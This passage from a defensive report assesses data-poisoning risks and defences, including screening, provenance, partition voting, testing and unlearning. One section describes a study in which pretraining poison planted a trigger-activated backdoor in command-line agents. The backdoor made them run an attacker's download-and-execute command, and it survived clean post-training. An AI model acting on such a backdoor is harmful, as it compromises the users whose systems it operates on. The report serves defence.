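In the third case, a company fine-tunes a language model on 5,040 questions and answers from its users, some of them confidential. Each free account can submit 50 examples, and an attacker opens two accounts to submit 100 poisons. The best detector Furukawa and Oprea tried would leave about 61 of them in the data. In one of their experiments, 50 poisons let an attacker extract about 445 training questions instead of 120. The company cannot take back leaked questions, so the rating is severe.

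| Finding | Images, no checks | Images, range check | Crowdsourced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add data | Any website owner (assumed) | Any website owner (assumed) | Any account holder (assumed) |
| How much | 1,500 images, ε_d = 0.03 (assumed) | 1,500 images, ε_d = 0.03 (assumed) | 100 examples, ε_d = 0.02 (assumed) |
| What the screen removes | Nothing (no screen) | 181 poisons (measured elsewhere) | 39 poisons (measured elsewhere) |
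| Damage that remains | 39.35 points (measured elsewhere) | 7.21 points (measured elsewhere, attack not adaptive) | About 325 more questions exposed (measured elsewhere, with 50 poisons) |
| Cost of failure | 66 staff hours a day (assumed workload) | 12 staff hours a day (assumed workload) | Permanent loss of confidentiality (assumed) |
| Rating | High, provisional | Moderate, provisional | Severe, provisional |

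A better screen for text might lower the third rating, but the evidence does not transfer easily. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*) studied models that summarise documents. Their detector first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and estimates how strongly each example influences the model's loss on clean documents. Among the most influential 20%, it flags examples whose summaries reverse the document's sentiment, contain toxic language, contradict the facts or portray a social group unfairly.

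With 10% poison, the detector caught 90.4% of the poisoned examples in a standard attack, but only 73.8% when the attacker mixed examples of high, medium and low influence. At 73.8%, the detector would miss 26 of the 100 poisons in the third case. The reported precision of 84.6% implies a false positive rate of about 1.5%, so the company would also lose about 75 clean examples. Poison that teaches a model to repeat its training questions may not show any of the four signs, so the detector could miss all of it.

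Suppose instead that four named employees write 2,000 examples in-house, a colleague approves each one, and the system records both names. Each writer supplies a quarter of the dataset, a far larger share than the attacker has in any of the three cases. A dishonest writer could therefore do more damage, but the company knows who wrote each example and can question them. The rating is low if access logs confirm that nobody else can write to the storage. If the employees generate their answers with a language model, that model is another supplier, and *Phantom Transfer* showed that its influence may not be visible in the text.

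### Provenance and write access

Limiting write access works even when the poison is too well disguised for a screen to detect. In the first two cases, a cap of 50 images per website would force the attacker to run 30 websites. In the third, a cap per account achieves little while accounts are free, but a cap per paying customer would force the attacker to buy another subscription for each further batch of 50 images.

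The people who submit data should not be able to approve it, and nobody should be able to change an approved dataset without creating a new version. A new contributor's examples can wait until someone has reviewed a sample. If an account later turns out to be malicious, the company can use its records to find and remove everything the account supplied, including examples that looked normal.

A provenance record can show that an example came from a trusted supplier, but not that the supplier was honest or careful. The record may also name the wrong person if an attacker used a stolen account.

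### Training on separate partitions

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how many models a poison can reach. The method works for classifiers and does not depend on what the poison looks like.

1. A fixed rule (a hash function) assigns each training example to one of k partitions. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so an attacker cannot move other people's examples.
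2. The defender trains a separate classifier on each partition. Training has to be deterministic, with the examples sorted and the random seeds fixed, so that the same partition always produces the same classifier.
3. For each new input, the k classifiers vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or deleting one example changes one partition and so at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the prediction cannot change until the attacker has made more than

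(n₁ − n₂)/2

insertions or deletions, rounded down. (The formula counts one extra vote for any rival class that would win a tie.) Suppose 31 of 50 classifiers vote "cat" and 12 vote "dog". Nine poisons can at worst turn nine "cat" votes into "dog" votes, and "cat" still wins by 22 to 21. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy because each classifier trains on only a fraction of the data. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that the predictions for at least half the test images can withstand.

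| Dataset | Partitions | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

This would be a bad trade in the second case, because the range-checked head was still 85.82% accurate under attack, whereas the partitioned CIFAR-10 classifier was 70.16% accurate with no attack. The partitioned classifier's guarantee also covers only nine changes, far fewer than 1,500.

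A variant with linear heads does much better. Levine and Feizi learned features from all the CIFAR-10 images without labels, then trained 1,000 linear heads on separate sets of labels. Accuracy was 89.02%, and the predictions for half the test images were guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels. The guarantee covers only changed labels, because a poisoned image could affect the shared features.

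Using an extractor trained elsewhere may avoid that restriction. If the extractor is never trained on the new images, an inserted image can affect only one head, so the general guarantee applies. Accuracy might be close to the variant's, though Levine and Feizi did not test this arrangement.

The defender could also assign examples to partitions by contributor, so that all the images from one website go to the same partition. By the same argument, the guarantee would then hold for up to a certain number of malicious websites, however many images each one supplied. But the partitions would be uneven, and attackers could register more websites.

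The vote also protects against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by using each example to train several classifiers. Better voting schemes may not add much more. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, these methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the classifiers learn from as little data as possible. These methods don't directly help with the third case, because language models that write free text rarely produce identical answers to count as votes.

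### A poisoned base model

Neither screening nor partitioning the fine-tuning data helps if the poison is already in the base model. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of practitioners fine-tuned third-party models, and about a quarter said they used none.

Clean fine-tuning data does not reliably repair such a model either. The main evidence is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the study of command-line agents mentioned earlier, which Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues published in October 2026. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. The most effective poison was ordinary documents, such as notes on software changes, stating that a trigger called for a particular command. The command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

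The models then went through three stages of clean post-training: instruction tuning, training on preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a user's machine. The other was a string of rare punctuation marks that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

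| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Each percentage is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the command. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If an agent produced the command in 7% of its answers to a prompt, that prompt would have about a 90% chance of counting as a success.

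For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after instruction-tuning and 92.7% at the end. It was low before post-training because the base model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Someone who tests a downloaded base model before fine-tuning could therefore miss a backdoor that becomes active afterwards.

The study's largest model is small by current standards. The command was fixed text, so the results may not apply to a backdoor that adapts to each system. The study also left out the extra phase of training on high-quality text that many developers now add after pre-training. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, which is a lot for an attacker to publish. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, but this figure comes from a single training run.

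An assessor should therefore treat the base model as a separate route and record who published it and what they say about its data.

### Tests after training

The basic test for a classifier is to measure its accuracy on trusted examples, class by class, and compare the results with those of a model trained only on trusted data. Without that comparison, the company in the second case might accept 86% accuracy as the best its images allow.

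Ordinary tests are much worse at detecting backdoors. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and never produced the command on a standard set of command-line tasks. Testers should therefore run an agent in an isolated environment with realistic file paths, customer names and project names, and record every command. They should also repeat each prompt. If a command appears in 5% of answers, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it, while 32 runs have a 19% chance.

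Some poison has no trigger but changes the model's behaviour in a more general way that can be detected. Thota and Nilizadeh made small changes to the opening sentences of documents, such as adding typing errors and swapping in synonyms, and measured how much more often a model left those sentences out of its summary. Clean models had an average sensitivity score of 3.0, while models trained with 10% poison scored at least 8.1, even when the attacker tried to avoid detection. The test needs no training data, but the evidence for it covers only summarisation models.

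No test can include every trigger, so an agent also needs limits on what it can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running the agent with few privileges, checking its commands before they run, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These limits work the same way whether the poison came from the base model or the fine-tuning data.

### Cleaning up later

Some owners may hope to skip screening the data and repair the model if something goes wrong. Machine unlearning is meant to make this possible by removing the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch.

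Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether several practical unlearning methods could make poisoned image classifiers and language models resemble models trained only on the clean examples. The methods failed against indiscriminate attacks, targeted attacks and a new attack called Gaussian poisoning, even with a relatively large compute budget. The researchers conclude that unlearning currently offers little benefit over retraining. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), they found that poisoning leaves residual effects in the model's internal representations and decision boundary after unlearning.

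Thota and Nilizadeh reported a better result in June 2026. They detected suspicious examples with an average precision of 92.6%, then adjusted the model to increase its loss on those examples, which reverses part of what it learned from them. Across nine models and six datasets, this removed 85.3% of the poisoned behaviour by their measure and hardly changed the quality of ordinary summaries.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Thota and Nilizadeh checked whether particular visible faults, such as reversed sentiment, disappeared from new summaries. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed measures to detect the poison's remaining influence. A model could pass the first kind of test and fail the second. The two studies also used different attacks and models.

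Retraining did better even in the favourable study. It removed 100% of the poisoned behaviour in 18 minutes, while unlearning took 14 minutes. Both methods first require finding the suspicious examples, which took another 14 minutes. Thota and Nilizadeh say elsewhere that their method is four to six times more efficient than retraining, which does not match these times. The saving is larger for big language models, where unlearning took about 8 minutes and retraining several hours. The paper also gives recovery under adaptive attack as 78–82% in the text but about 89–91% in the results table.

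Repairing a model after release therefore takes the same detection work as checking it before release, and the work starts after users have received the model. A company can retrain a classifier, but it cannot retract a leaked question or undo a command that ran on someone's machine. The company may also have lost the records that would show which examples to remove.

Deleting data can be part of an attack. In Di, Douglas and colleagues' *Hidden Poison*, the attacker adds a set of points that together have little effect, then asks the owner to delete some of them. An owner who has to honour deletion requests should test the model again after each large batch of deletions.

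### Should every pipeline screen its data?

One reason to give poisoning a low priority is that attackers may be unable to reach the training data. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, most respondents said that third parties could not access theirs. The strongest attacks also assume detailed knowledge of the pipeline, and screening for poisons takes time and removes good data. Grosse and colleagues note that a defence is worthwhile only if it costs less than the expected loss.

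The other side points to the damage a successful attack could do, such as hijacking coding agents, which Minnich and colleagues warn about. A low average risk offers little reassurance to a company whose agent can access customers' systems, and the simplest checks take very little effort.

A break-even calculation can help with the images. Suppose the range check takes four hours to build and reduces the staff time lost to an attack by 54 hours a day, from 66 to 12. On average, it saves more time than it took to build if there is more than about a 7% chance of one day of attack while it is in use. A more complex screen that took 80 hours to build and prevented all the remaining damage would need nearly seven days of attack to break even. Unlike a multiplied score, this calculation leaves the probability of attack unknown and shows how high it would have to be to justify each defence.

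If outsiders can add data to a pipeline, the threat to it is no lower because they usually cannot do so elsewhere. Format checks, range checks, removal of duplicates and caps on contributors take little enough effort to use by default. More demanding screens and adaptive tests make sense when an outsider can supply enough data to do damage and the failure would be rated high or severe.

For text, the case for screening by default is weaker than its supporters suggest, because cheap checks miss most well-written poison. A company that fine-tunes on crowdsourced text would do better to spend money first on limiting contributors, keeping confidential material out of the training data and restricting what the finished model can do.
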